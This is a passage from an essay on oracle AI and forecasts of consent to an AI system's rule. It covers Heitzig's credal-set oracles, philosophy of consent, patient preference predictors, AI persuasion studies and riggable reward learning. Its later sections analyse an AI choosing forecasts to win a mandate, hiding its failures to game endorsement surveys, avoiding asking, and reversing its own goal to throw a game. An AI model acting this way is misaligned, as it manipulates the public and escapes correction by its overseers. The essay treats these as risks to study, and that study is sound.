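Armstrong replied that such an oracle can still be very useful. Suppose a funder has to choose among a million AI safety projects. The operators commit to funding two random teams for a year and comparing the results if the answer is hidden. They ask which team would most consistently beat its rivals. The answer describes a world where nobody read it, but a team that does well in that world would probably do well in ours too.

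One entrant in the contest proposed a more general question. If the oracle's answer stays hidden, you wait a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. The oracle has to predict that message, which might contain a scientific paper or the location of a disaster. A sound proof in the paper is still sound when people read it, and an earthquake strikes whether or not anyone was warned. The number of deaths does depend on the warning, so that forecast may turn out too high, but fewer deaths than predicted would be a good outcome.

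Sometimes people want to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, for example, needs to know the risk without treatment. For this reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prefer holdout sets to a risk score that correctly predicts what happens when doctors use it.

An unread forecast can also give the right verdict with the wrong number. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer does not change which answer is best. In their experiment with 26 companies, publishing the oracle's profit forecasts makes them wrong, but the leading company still comes first. Similarly, if the oracle forecasts 45 per cent acceptance on the consent curve, 37.5 per cent accept after reading the forecast, so the oracle was right that there would be no majority. The question still fails Armstrong and O'Rourke's test, because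 a forecast of a majority might also have come true. When people react against forecasts, as drivers do when they avoid a predicted jam, the verdict can be wrong too.

Heitzig's objection matters most when readers' own effort or money determines the outcome and the exact number is important. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, mention real prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable, and a low one suggests a hidden flaw. Once potential partners have seen the market, knowing what the person's chances would have been without it is of little use.

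### Three correct forecasts for one startup

Heitzig doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn. He worries instead about the oracle's choice among several correct answers. In the startup example, a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once people had read it. An oracle that has to give one number must therefore choose whether the company will probably fail or probably succeed, and the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

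Hudson and Treutlein point out that if the operators told the oracle to choose whichever forecast is best for humanity, they would have to give it the right values, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the system that Bengio's group proposes, avoids the wrong-world objection by asking the predictor how likely an event would be if it gave the answer *q*, for many values of *q*. But several values of *q* may be correct, and a footnote suggests choosing the one that "commits the least about the future", without defining the phrase. If it means the probability closest to one half, the system would announce 0.5 on the consent curve, where the smallest error could tip the vote either way.

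Heitzig has a more exact way for an oracle to commit to as little as possible. His oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a fixed rule determines which set.

### Sets that stay correct when people narrow them down

Let *f(C)* be the result after people read the set *C*. If *C* contains only the number *p*, the result is *g(p)*, as before. If the oracle gives the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer, the result is the baseline.

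Requiring only that the result lie somewhere in the announced set is too weak, because the full range from 0 to 1 always passes. It also doesn't identify a single smallest set. For the startup, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose.

Heitzig therefore requires more. A set is strongly self-consistent if

*C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }*,

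where *C′* stands for any part of *C*, including the whole set and the empty set. People who read a set may narrow it down, for instance by looking only at its lowest number. Whichever part they adopt, the result must lie in the set, and every number in the set must be the result of adopting some part of it. The second requirement rules out answers that are needlessly wide. On the consent curve, single forecasts can produce any result from 0.15 to 0.85. But if people read that whole range and adopt its lowest number, about 19 per cent accept, so the range includes results that it would not produce.

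Because the empty set is a subset of every set, every strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline. This requirement removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. On the consent curve, a set containing only 0.8 fails because 45 per cent accept if people take nothing from it. Adding 0.45 isn't enough, because 37.5 per cent accept if people adopt 0.45, and 24.4 per cent accept if they adopt 0.375. Every acceptable set must therefore contain this whole sequence and its limit, 0.2, but need not contain 0.8. Strictly, the limit is guaranteed only if the rules require sets to include their limits.

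### Why there is always a smallest answer

The existence of a smallest strongly self-consistent set follows from a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. Call a set airtight if adopting any part of it gives a result inside it. The argument then has four steps:

1. The full range from 0 to 1 is airtight, so there is at least one airtight set.
2. Let *M* contain the numbers that all airtight sets share. Any part of *M* is also a part of every airtight set, so its result lies in all of them, and therefore in *M*. This makes *M* airtight.
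3. Let *R* contain all the results of adopting parts of *M*. Since *R* lies inside *M*, any part of *R* is also a part of *M*, and its result is in *R*. So *R* is airtight too, and *M* must lie inside it.
4. *M* and *R* lie inside each other, so they are the same set. This means that *M* is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is airtight and so contains *M*, which makes *M* the smallest.

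This argument holds even if people's reactions are not continuous, whereas the proof that a single self-fulfilling forecast exists requires continuity. In the earlier example, turnout is 70 per cent after a forecast below 50 per cent and 30 per cent after any other, so no single forecast is correct. Suppose that turnout is 60 per cent without a forecast, and either 30 or 70 per cent when people read a set of numbers. The smallest strongly self-consistent answer is then "30, 60 or 70 per cent".

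If people don't react to forecasts at all, the smallest set contains one number, the ordinary forecast.

### Intervals on the consent curve

A set of scattered numbers is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that can report only intervals. He proves a simple result for this case under three conditions:

- The reaction curve *g* is continuous.
- A higher forecast never produces a lower result.
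- Announcing a range never produces a result outside the span of results that its individual numbers would produce. Heitzig calls this the no-overshoot condition.

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated correction, starting from the baseline, would eventually reach.

The consent curve meets the first two conditions. The third concerns reactions to ranges, which the curve does not describe, so it has to be an extra assumption. With a baseline of 0.45, the answer is the interval from 0.20 to 0.45. The interval has to contain the same falling sequence as before, so its lower end is 0.20, and no number in it produces a result above 0.45.

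| Unread baseline | Smallest interval | Share that accepts after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.375 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.475 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.80 | 0.525 to 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.625 to 0.80 |

The last column assumes that people adopt at least some of the interval. One end of each interval is the counterfactual oracle's answer, so Heitzig's method keeps the unread forecast and adds how the public might respond to reading one. The rule also treats acceptance and refusal alike. If the operators instead ask what share would refuse, an answer of 0.20 to 0.45 becomes 0.55 to 0.80.

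If the baseline, the share of people who would accept without a forecast, is 0.45, the whole interval lies below one half and the oracle finds no majority. Raising the baseline to 0.55 moves the whole interval above one half, so the oracle finds a majority, even though people react to forecasts in the same way in both cases.

A difference of two percentage points is enough if it crosses the tipping point at 0.5. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.49 in one case and 0.51 in the other, so readers could see that the cases were close. But the intervals look completely different, because one extends to 0.20 and the other to 0.80. If the true baseline is 0.49, about one in four surveys of 1,000 people would put it above 0.5.

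Heitzig would defend the jump, because corrections lead the public to different forecasts depending on which side of the tipping point it starts. He rejects extending the interval to the nearest stable self-fulfilling forecast instead. If the startup's baseline were 0.6, that forecast would be 0.9. But if people adopted 0.6, the chance of success would drop to about 0.54, outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9.

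Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. On the consent curve, it gives 0.20 to 0.80 for all four baselines in the table. A small error in the baseline no longer matters, but the answer also no longer shows whether a majority would accept. He leaves open which version is better.

### Choices that remain with the designers

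The oracle's designers choose the rule that fixes what it reports. Heitzig's calculations for the startup, with a baseline of 0.4, show how much the report depends on that choice. He assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the result towards 0.4. If the oracle can report any set, the smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated numbers such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. If it can report only intervals, the same reactions give 0.10 to 0.40. The even-handed version gives 0.10 to 0.90.

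Rounding can also widen the answer. Heitzig rounds the ends of an interval so that the calculation finishes in a limited number of steps, and rounds them outwards so that the published answer never looks more precise than it is. Suppose the baseline on the consent curve is 0.49 and the oracle reports in steps of 0.04. Its first interval has to be 0.48–0.52, which includes numbers on both sides of the tipping point, so the answer widens to the range 0.20–0.80.

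The designers must also decide what counts as the baseline. Heitzig uses the result when the oracle declines to answer, but a public refusal could make voters suspect that the system is hiding a bad forecast. They have no reason to suspect this if a public lottery decides whether the answer is withheld. A third possible baseline is a world without forecasters, which had an acceptance rate of 41.5 per cent in the earlier ballot example. If these baselines fall on different sides of the tipping point, the designers' choice between them determines the finding.

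The designers can at least publish these choices before anyone asks a question. Heitzig offers his rule as a replacement for the audited criteria that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. But he acknowledges that the scaffold in that paper publishes a single output, while his rule produces a set.

### Reactions to forecasts nobody has announced

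To find the smallest set, the oracle has to predict how people would react to many announcements it will never make. Heitzig suggests training a neural network to predict the result of each possible announcement. A separate search program uses these predictions to build the set. Scoring a set-valued forecast directly is difficult, but the network predicts a single probability for each set, so developers can use an ordinary proper scoring rule. Training must not adjust the network based on which set the search selects. Otherwise, the network could learn to mispredict reactions in ways that lead to more predictable outcomes.

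The developers see a result only for the set they publish. Heitzig lists estimating the reactions to all the other sets as an open problem. On the consent curve, suppose the network puts the tipping point at 0.44 instead of 0.50 but is right about the other two self-fulfilling forecasts. A baseline of 0.45 is then on the wrong side of the tipping point, and the oracle reports 0.45 to 0.80. The mistake might go unnoticed, because if people who read this interval pay most attention to its upper end, about 80 per cent accept and the forecast seems correct.

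Reactions to ranges may be even harder to estimate, and the interval theorem depends on them. Suppose the baseline is 0.55, but voters distrust vague forecasts, so only 48 per cent accept after reading "55 to 80 per cent". The interval then has to include 0.48, which is below the tipping point, so it also has to include everything down to 0.20. This one unexpected reaction widens the interval to 0.20 to 0.80, which no longer shows whether a majority will accept.

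### Readers who act on one end

Strong self-consistency guarantees that the result stays inside the set if people act on only part of it, but it doesn't determine where in the set the result will fall. With an interval of 0.20 to 0.45, the verdict is the same wherever the result falls, because every value in the interval is a minority.

If the oracle gives the even-handed interval of 0.20 to 0.80, the way that interval is reported can decide the vote. A newspaper might report that as many as 80 per cent would accept the system's rule, and if readers adopt that number, 80 per cent do. If it reports the lower end and readers adopt that, 20 per cent do. Readers who take the midpoint adopt 0.5, the tipping point. The interval leaves open whether the system gets a mandate, but anyone who controls how it reaches the public can still decide that, including the system itself if it writes the summary.

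## What a forecast of consent would have to predict

Heitzig's oracle and the counterfactual oracle both forecast how many people will vote yes. Operators want that number because they hope it will show that the system has a mandate. But political philosophers disagree about what sort of agreement, if any, gives a ruler the right to rule, and a count of votes is only one candidate. Operators who ask whether people consent could mean at least four things:

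| What the system forecasts | When anyone observes the outcome |
|---|---|
| How people will vote, with the forecast published | As soon as officials count the votes |
| How they would vote if nobody published a forecast | Only if nobody does publish one |
| What they would accept if they were informed and reasoned well | Never |
| What they will endorse after living under the system | Years later, and only if the system takes power |

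The answers can differ even for a single voter. Suppose a woman votes yes because a published forecast has convinced her that yes will win. She would have voted no without the forecast, and also if she had read the full terms, which let the system cancel later votes. Five years later, she tells a survey that she is content, which counts as a yes.

The operators could get closer to what informed people would accept by briefing a random sample of voters for a week and then polling them. The poll would show how people vote after that particular briefing, but someone would still have to decide what the briefing should include and what counts as reasoning well. If the forecast is that people would come to endorse the system later, and they reject it now, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. People can find out that such a forecast is false only by letting the system rule.

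### A contract nobody signed

John Rawls argued that the just principles for a society are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes and convictions. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

He imagines a poker game in which the players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but that doesn't commit him now. It only shows that the proposal is fair, which the first player could have argued directly. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable.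 No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

By the same reasoning, a correct forecast that 80 per cent of people would accept a system's rule if informed puts nobody under an obligation. It suggests that there are good reasons to accept the rule, and the system could just give people those reasons.

Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. The doctor may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The man was already inclined to agree when the doctor had to decide, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

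Simmons (2005), in *Consent Theory for Libertarians*, argues that political obligation and a state's legitimacy depend on actual consent. His *Political Obligation and Authority* describes legitimacy as a moral right to make laws, enforce them and be obeyed. On a strict reading of this theory, a majority is not enough, because one person's consent cannot bind another. Even if a forecast correctly predicted 80 per cent acceptance, the other 20 per cent would have no obligation from consent.

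According to Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, even a real yes binds only if it is voluntary, which rules out coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. A system that threatened to cut off the electricity of anyone who voted no would clearly violate this requirement. The woman who voted with the expected majority is a harder case, because nobody threatened her. But if the system picked its forecast to win votes like hers, she has some ground to complain of undue influence.

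Whether consent is binding also depends on what people consent to. Most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave, and it is doubtful whether people could bind themselves to a ruler they can never remove.

### What hypothetical consent can justify

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts Dworkin's point that hypothetical consent doesn't create obligations. Someone who weeds your garden without asking can't demand $25 just because you would have agreed to pay it. But Stark defends hypothetical consent as a way to show that political principles are justified.

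Her argument starts from the need to justify political principles to everyone who lives under them, even though people disagree deeply about morality. Philosophers therefore imagine idealised people who reason well and know what matters. In some versions, these people don't know irrelevant facts, such as their own wealth. If they would choose a principle, real people have a reason to adopt it.

Critics object that ideal choosers would pick a principle because it is just, so their choice adds nothing to the argument. Stark answers that for Rawls and Thomas Nagel, a principle is just because people in a fair position would choose it, much as the result of a fair procedure is fair whatever it turns out to be.

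The answer then depends on how the philosopher describes the ideal choosers. Stark contrasts Hobbesian theories, in which the choosers are only rational, with theories such as T. M. Scanlon's, in which they also have a moral motive. Choosers who are only self-interested might accept a competent AI ruler for security, but choosers who also want terms that nobody could reasonably reject might refuse a ruler that nobody can dismiss. Whoever writes the forecaster's question has to pick one of these descriptions, and no later observation can show that they picked the wrong one.

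Stark also argues that consent can license coercion only if people really gave it. A patient may have excellent reasons for an operation, but if surgeons operate against her will, she has not had it voluntarily. Rawls, for example, bases the duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions, not on the imaginary contract. So even a perfect forecast of what informed people would accept could at most show that the arrangement is justified, and would not give the system a right to make anyone obey.

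Some philosophers have held that if you have a duty to consent to an arrangement, it binds you even if you refuse. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) opposes this view. A typical example is a person who needs your car to get urgent medical help. If the view were true of governments, a system that could prove people ought to accept its rule would not need to hold a vote. The philosopher Jean Hampton thinks that hypothetical consent already implies a Platonic idea of authority, like that of the philosopher kings in Plato's *Republic*. Her worry applies well to an AI forecaster, because the claim that it knows what people would want if they reasoned properly is very close to a philosopher king's claim to rule.

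### Acceptance that power produces

Surveys of people who already live under a ruler avoid the problem of imaginary contracts, because real people give the answers. Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to coerce them, even though affirming it is not the same as consenting. Simmons rejects accounts that rest authority on people's attitudes, because a state could then gain authority by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects.

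Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the idea that power does not justify itself. A state that claims authority over people, rather than merely dominating them, owes each of them a justification. The Spartans made no such claim over the Helots, whom they had enslaved and openly treated as enemies. But a state can drill people into accepting its justification, so Williams adds the critical theory principle, under which acceptance does not count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. He considers the principle sound but admits that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means.

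In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes one way acceptance can go wrong without any indoctrination. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though he loses nothing if you count only satisfied wants. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that his term covers only unconscious adjustment, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and not a deliberate change in what someone wants.

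An invented example shows how the two tests work. Of 100 people, 45 accept a system's rule at the start. It takes power anyway, and five years later 75 accept it. The original 45 have not changed their minds, and the other 30 have these reasons:

| Reason for the change | People | Williams's test | Elster's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and courts work better | 10 | Depends on the meaning of "produced by" | No objection |
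| The system hides news of its failures | 12 | Does not count | Does not apply |
| They stopped wanting elections once they could not have them | 8 | Depends on the meaning of "produced by" | Suspect |

Without the 12 who were misled and the 8 who adapted, 55 people accept. If we also exclude the 10 who like the hospitals, because the system used its power to improve those hospitals, the total falls to 45 and is no longer a majority. Excluding them seems too strict, because no ruler could then earn acceptance by ruling well.

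Newey writes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams would settle such cases by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. The 10 probably would, since they could still see that the hospitals had improved. Many of the 12 might not, once journalists could report freely. The question is sensible, but its answer is another outcome that nobody can observe while the system is in power. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also finds the principle hard to reconcile with Williams's wider aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life.

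If operators scored forecasts of later endorsement against the survey, a forecast of 75 per cent would get full marks. A forecaster that also governed could make that forecast come true by hiding its own failures. It could influence the result with all the powers of a government, not just by publishing a number.

Williams's wording doesn't strictly cover a forecast published before the vote, because the system has no coercive power then. His reason for the principle arguably does, since announcing 80 per cent on the consent curve produces 80 per cent acceptance. A candidate's speech also produces acceptance, but it contains claims about the candidate that voters can judge. The forecast gives voters information only about one another, so it gives them no reason to think that the system would govern well.

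### Predicting what patients would choose

The nearest thing to forecast consent today is in medicine, where doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate what a patient who can't decide would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those appointed by law.

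Discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate in those studies either, though the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71 per cent and includes a study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a very simple rule based on American opinion polls. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the situations where the rule could be compared with surrogates, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time and they were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both scores were above 68 per cent, probably because these situations were easier.

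Such accuracy figures mean little unless we also know how evenly opinion divides. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75 per cent said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A predictor that answered "no" for everyone would be right for three in four of them without using any information about the individual.

Critics objected that population-based predictors don't respect a patient's autonomy, because they rely on what similar people want and not on the patient's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend their proposal for a language model trained further on a patient's own writings, records or interviews, but they have not yet finished a prototype. Starke and Jox, who had criticised the idea, used other machine-learning methods to build a related system, which was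 up to 70.6 per cent accurate.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, such a simulation gets 68 per cent right, not 85. The simulations therefore compare less favourably with surrogates than they first appear to, although the survey and the medical studies asked different questions.

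Several objections concern how well such a model could know a person:

- Critics say that it wouldn't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether someone wants treatment even if you don't know why, and that relatives often get this wrong.
- People present a polished version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues would use other sources too, and point out that people may also say what sounds good when they plan their care with a doctor.
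- Relatives may feel unable to argue with a machine's answer. Earp and colleagues want its use to be optional, with doctors and families still responsible for the decision.

Nobody can check the prediction with the patient, who may die or may recover with different views. Earp and colleagues accept this but say it applies to every method, including asking the family. They would test predictors against healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions.

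Testing the model against what people say while healthy doesn't quite match its designers' aim. A commentator asked whether the model should predict what patients would actually choose or what best fits their values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second, since doctors should not withhold a drip from an unconscious patient merely because he was terrified of needles. But when he was healthy, he might well have told a researcher that he would refuse the drip. The test would then count a prediction that discounted his fear as an error, even though the designers wanted that prediction.

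### When the forecaster gains from a yes

Doctors predict an incapacitated patient's choice because they can't ask him. Voters are conscious and can be asked, so Dworkin's exception for the bleeding man does not apply to them. The patient also doesn't read the prediction, so it cannot change what he wanted. A patient preference predictor, as its designers describe it, gains nothing from either answer.

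In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of these predictors, but one of the main concerns in the interviews was that hospitals or others might use them to deny expensive care.

An accuracy figure would not reveal this kind of abuse. Suppose that 40 of 100 people would accept a system's rule and 60 would refuse, and the system predicts 70 of their answers correctly. If half of its 30 mistakes are acceptances counted as refusals and half are the reverse, it reports 40 per cent acceptance, which is right. If all 30 are refusals counted as acceptances, its accuracy is the same, but it reports 70 per cent acceptance and so wrongly claims that a majority would accept its rule.

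Operators could find this bias by asking some of the 100 people directly and counting the mistakes in each direction. In a hospital, the family and doctors can also overrule a prediction they don't believe. Once the forecaster governs, there may be no one left who can overrule it, and it may control the survey that would expose its mistakes.

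## Applying the designs to consent to the forecaster's own rule

Someone who wanted to use a forecast as proof of a mandate might argue as follows:

1. If voters read a forecast, it can change how they vote, so the result no longer shows what they would have accepted without it.
2. A suitable design, such as a counterfactual oracle, removes this distortion.
3. A forecast from such a system therefore shows what people really accept, and it can support the system's claim to a mandate.

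No published source appears to make or reject this argument. The reasoning below is therefore new, but it relies on published evidence about voters, persuasion and AI systems that learn their goals from people.

A forecast can still distort a vote when the forecaster has no reward for distorting it. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by swaying voters, yet on the consent curve its honest answer of 45 per cent lowers acceptance to 37.5 per cent once people read it. Operators could prevent this by hiding every answer until after the vote. But voters would still hear from the system in other ways, and nobody would know whether the forecast was right until people had voted.

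### How election forecasts affect voters

Forecasts affect voters, but most of the evidence is about whether people vote, not which side they choose. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The two figures were equivalent, with an expected share of 55 per cent corresponding to an 87 per cent chance of winning. On average, people who read "55 per cent of the vote" expected her to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while those who read "87 per cent chance" expected her to get 64.6 per cent and were more certain about who would win.

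The second experiment was a game in which 1,171 people each played five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by about 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, and by about 6.9 when it was 40 points from even. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

The consent forecasts in the earlier examples are also forecasts of a share. On the consent curve, raising the announced share from 45 to 55 per cent raises acceptance by 25 points, a far stronger reaction than any in these experiments. If real voters react much more weakly, there is only one self-fulfilling forecast, and publishing it would matter only in a close vote. But a newspaper could easily convert a forecast share into a chance of winning, and the game did not test whether people change sides.

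Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. In field experiments, telephone calls saying that a race was close raised turnout, but postcards with a similar message did not.

Lower turnout can change who wins without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 51 of every 100 people would vote to refuse a system's rule and 49 would vote to accept it. If a forecast of almost certain refusal keeps 7 per cent of the refusers at home and none of the accepters, about 47 refuse and 49 accept. In the game, however, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether a player's team was ahead or behind. If both sides stay at home at the same rate, the result is the same, but fewer people take part.

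### Persuasion without a forecast

A system can also try to persuade people to accept its rule by talking to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. People did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

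Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, talking to the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position the AI argued for. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

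In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' own, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

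Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for an ordinary policy, because voters can change their minds at the next election. But if people vote on whether to accept a permanent ruler the day after talking to the system, a temporary change of opinion could have a permanent result.

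None of the conversations was about accepting an AI government, and people may resist a machine that argues for its own power. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and nobody argued the other side in the same conversation. Even so, the experiments give stronger evidence that AI can change opinions through conversation than the election studies give that published vote shares can change them. Hiding a forecast doesn't stop the system from persuading voters in conversation, so an election authority might achieve more by limiting how much the system could say to them.

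A system that already governs can also change opinions through its policies, and doing so may improve its forecasting score. If the operators score each hidden forecast against one person's yes or no, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic loss of 0.2475 when 45 per cent would accept the system's rule, but only 0.0475 when 95 per cent would. So the system can cut its loss by about four fifths if it first makes the public almost unanimous. Scoring the forecast against the share of many people who say yes would remove most of this reward, but not the system's other reasons to stay in power. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so their safety argument doesn't apply to an oracle that also governs.

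### Forecasts that people know about but cannot read

Even a hidden forecast might affect people who know that it exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested a related effect on 1,305 people, most of whom played a version of Newcomb's paradox. Players could take Box B alone or both boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

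In an experiment with 601 people, between 42 and 45 per cent left the extra dollar behind when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15 per cent when they believed a random device had filled the box. The participants didn't see the prediction before choosing, and no AI had really made one. In written scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

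The players had a reason to guess the AI's supposed prediction, because it determined how much they would earn. Voters gain nothing by matching a sealed forecast, so the experiments do not show that one would change a vote. They are still a reason to test for an effect before assuming that people would vote the same way if no forecaster existed.

### A forecast that needs a vote

Operators can score a hidden forecast of a vote only if the vote takes place. The vote itself then shows whether people accept the system's rule, so the forecast adds nothing to the system's authority.

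A defender of the argument could reply that only some of the votes need to happen. Suppose 100 towns must each decide whether the system will run their affairs. Ten towns, chosen at random, vote, and the hidden forecasts prove accurate in all ten. That would be a good reason to trust the forecasts for the other 90. Relying on them might even be a sensible way to settle small questions that a town could easily reopen, such as library opening hours. But the people in those 90 towns have not agreed to let the system run their affairs, and operators who can organise votes in ten towns can also organise them in the rest.

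Finding out whether a forecaster of national votes is any good also takes a very long time. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, consider a forecaster that picks the winner 75 per cent of the time. It would need 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of a better record than coin tosses. Forecasts of vote shares would reveal differences sooner, because scoring them measures the size of each forecaster's error. But the wait would be far longer if the operators scored only the few forecasts that a random draw had hidden.

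Breaking the result down by district helps less than one might expect. Let *N* be the number of districts, *T* the number of elections, *σ²* the variance of a single hit or miss, and *ρ* the correlation between hits in different districts at the same election. Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

*σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T*.

Adding districts shrinks only the first term. If *ρ* is 0.2, one election with 500 districts gives about as much information as five independent results, and adding districts can never raise that above five. The districts are correlated because a forecaster that misjudges the national mood is wrong in nearly every district.

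A further problem is that votes on a permanent ruler stop once people say yes. If a country refuses nine times and accepts the tenth, a forecaster that always predicted refusal has been right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about the vote that put the system in power. There will be no later vote on which to correct the forecaster.

### Systems that can choose what they learn

The closest formal parallel comes from research on AI systems that act while still learning their goals from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call such a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change, on average, what it ends up learning.

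Their example is a child who will follow whatever career a parent recommends. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can earn 10 points by the standard for bankers, but only 1 by the standard for doctors. A child who wants the most points therefore asks the mother, which amounts to choosing the career rather than learning which one is right. The child would still ask her if doing so lost a point by either standard, because 9 is more than 1.

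A system facing voters like those on the consent curve is in the same position. A majority will tell it to rule if it announces 80 per cent and not to rule if it announces 20 per cent. If it treats the vote as its instruction and can achieve more in power than out of it, it will announce 80 per cent, and it can truthfully say that it is doing what the voters told it to do.

A riggable system may also avoid asking. In one test, a simple agent moved around a small grid where it could collect money, collect a stethoscope or visit a parent. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent learned not to visit either. Until it asked, it was scored as half banker and half doctor, so the money was worth 5 points instead of 10. It scored 4.9 on this measure, but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have set. A government that expects to lose a referendum can similarly avoid holding one. The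 grid is far too simple to show how often real systems would do this, but it shows that the behaviour doesn't require any wish to deceive.

Checking that a system leaves the average result unchanged is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half whether or not it reverses the rule, but it will do so because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

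Armstrong and colleagues prefer learning processes they call uninfluenceable, in which what the system learns depends only on facts outside its control. In their example, an agent that must pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal people would have put there had they never switched it on, what it writes has no effect on which goal it must pursue. They regard the counterfactual oracle as a version of this idea. For a mandate, the system would be instructed to rule only if people would have voted for its rule had it never been switched on.

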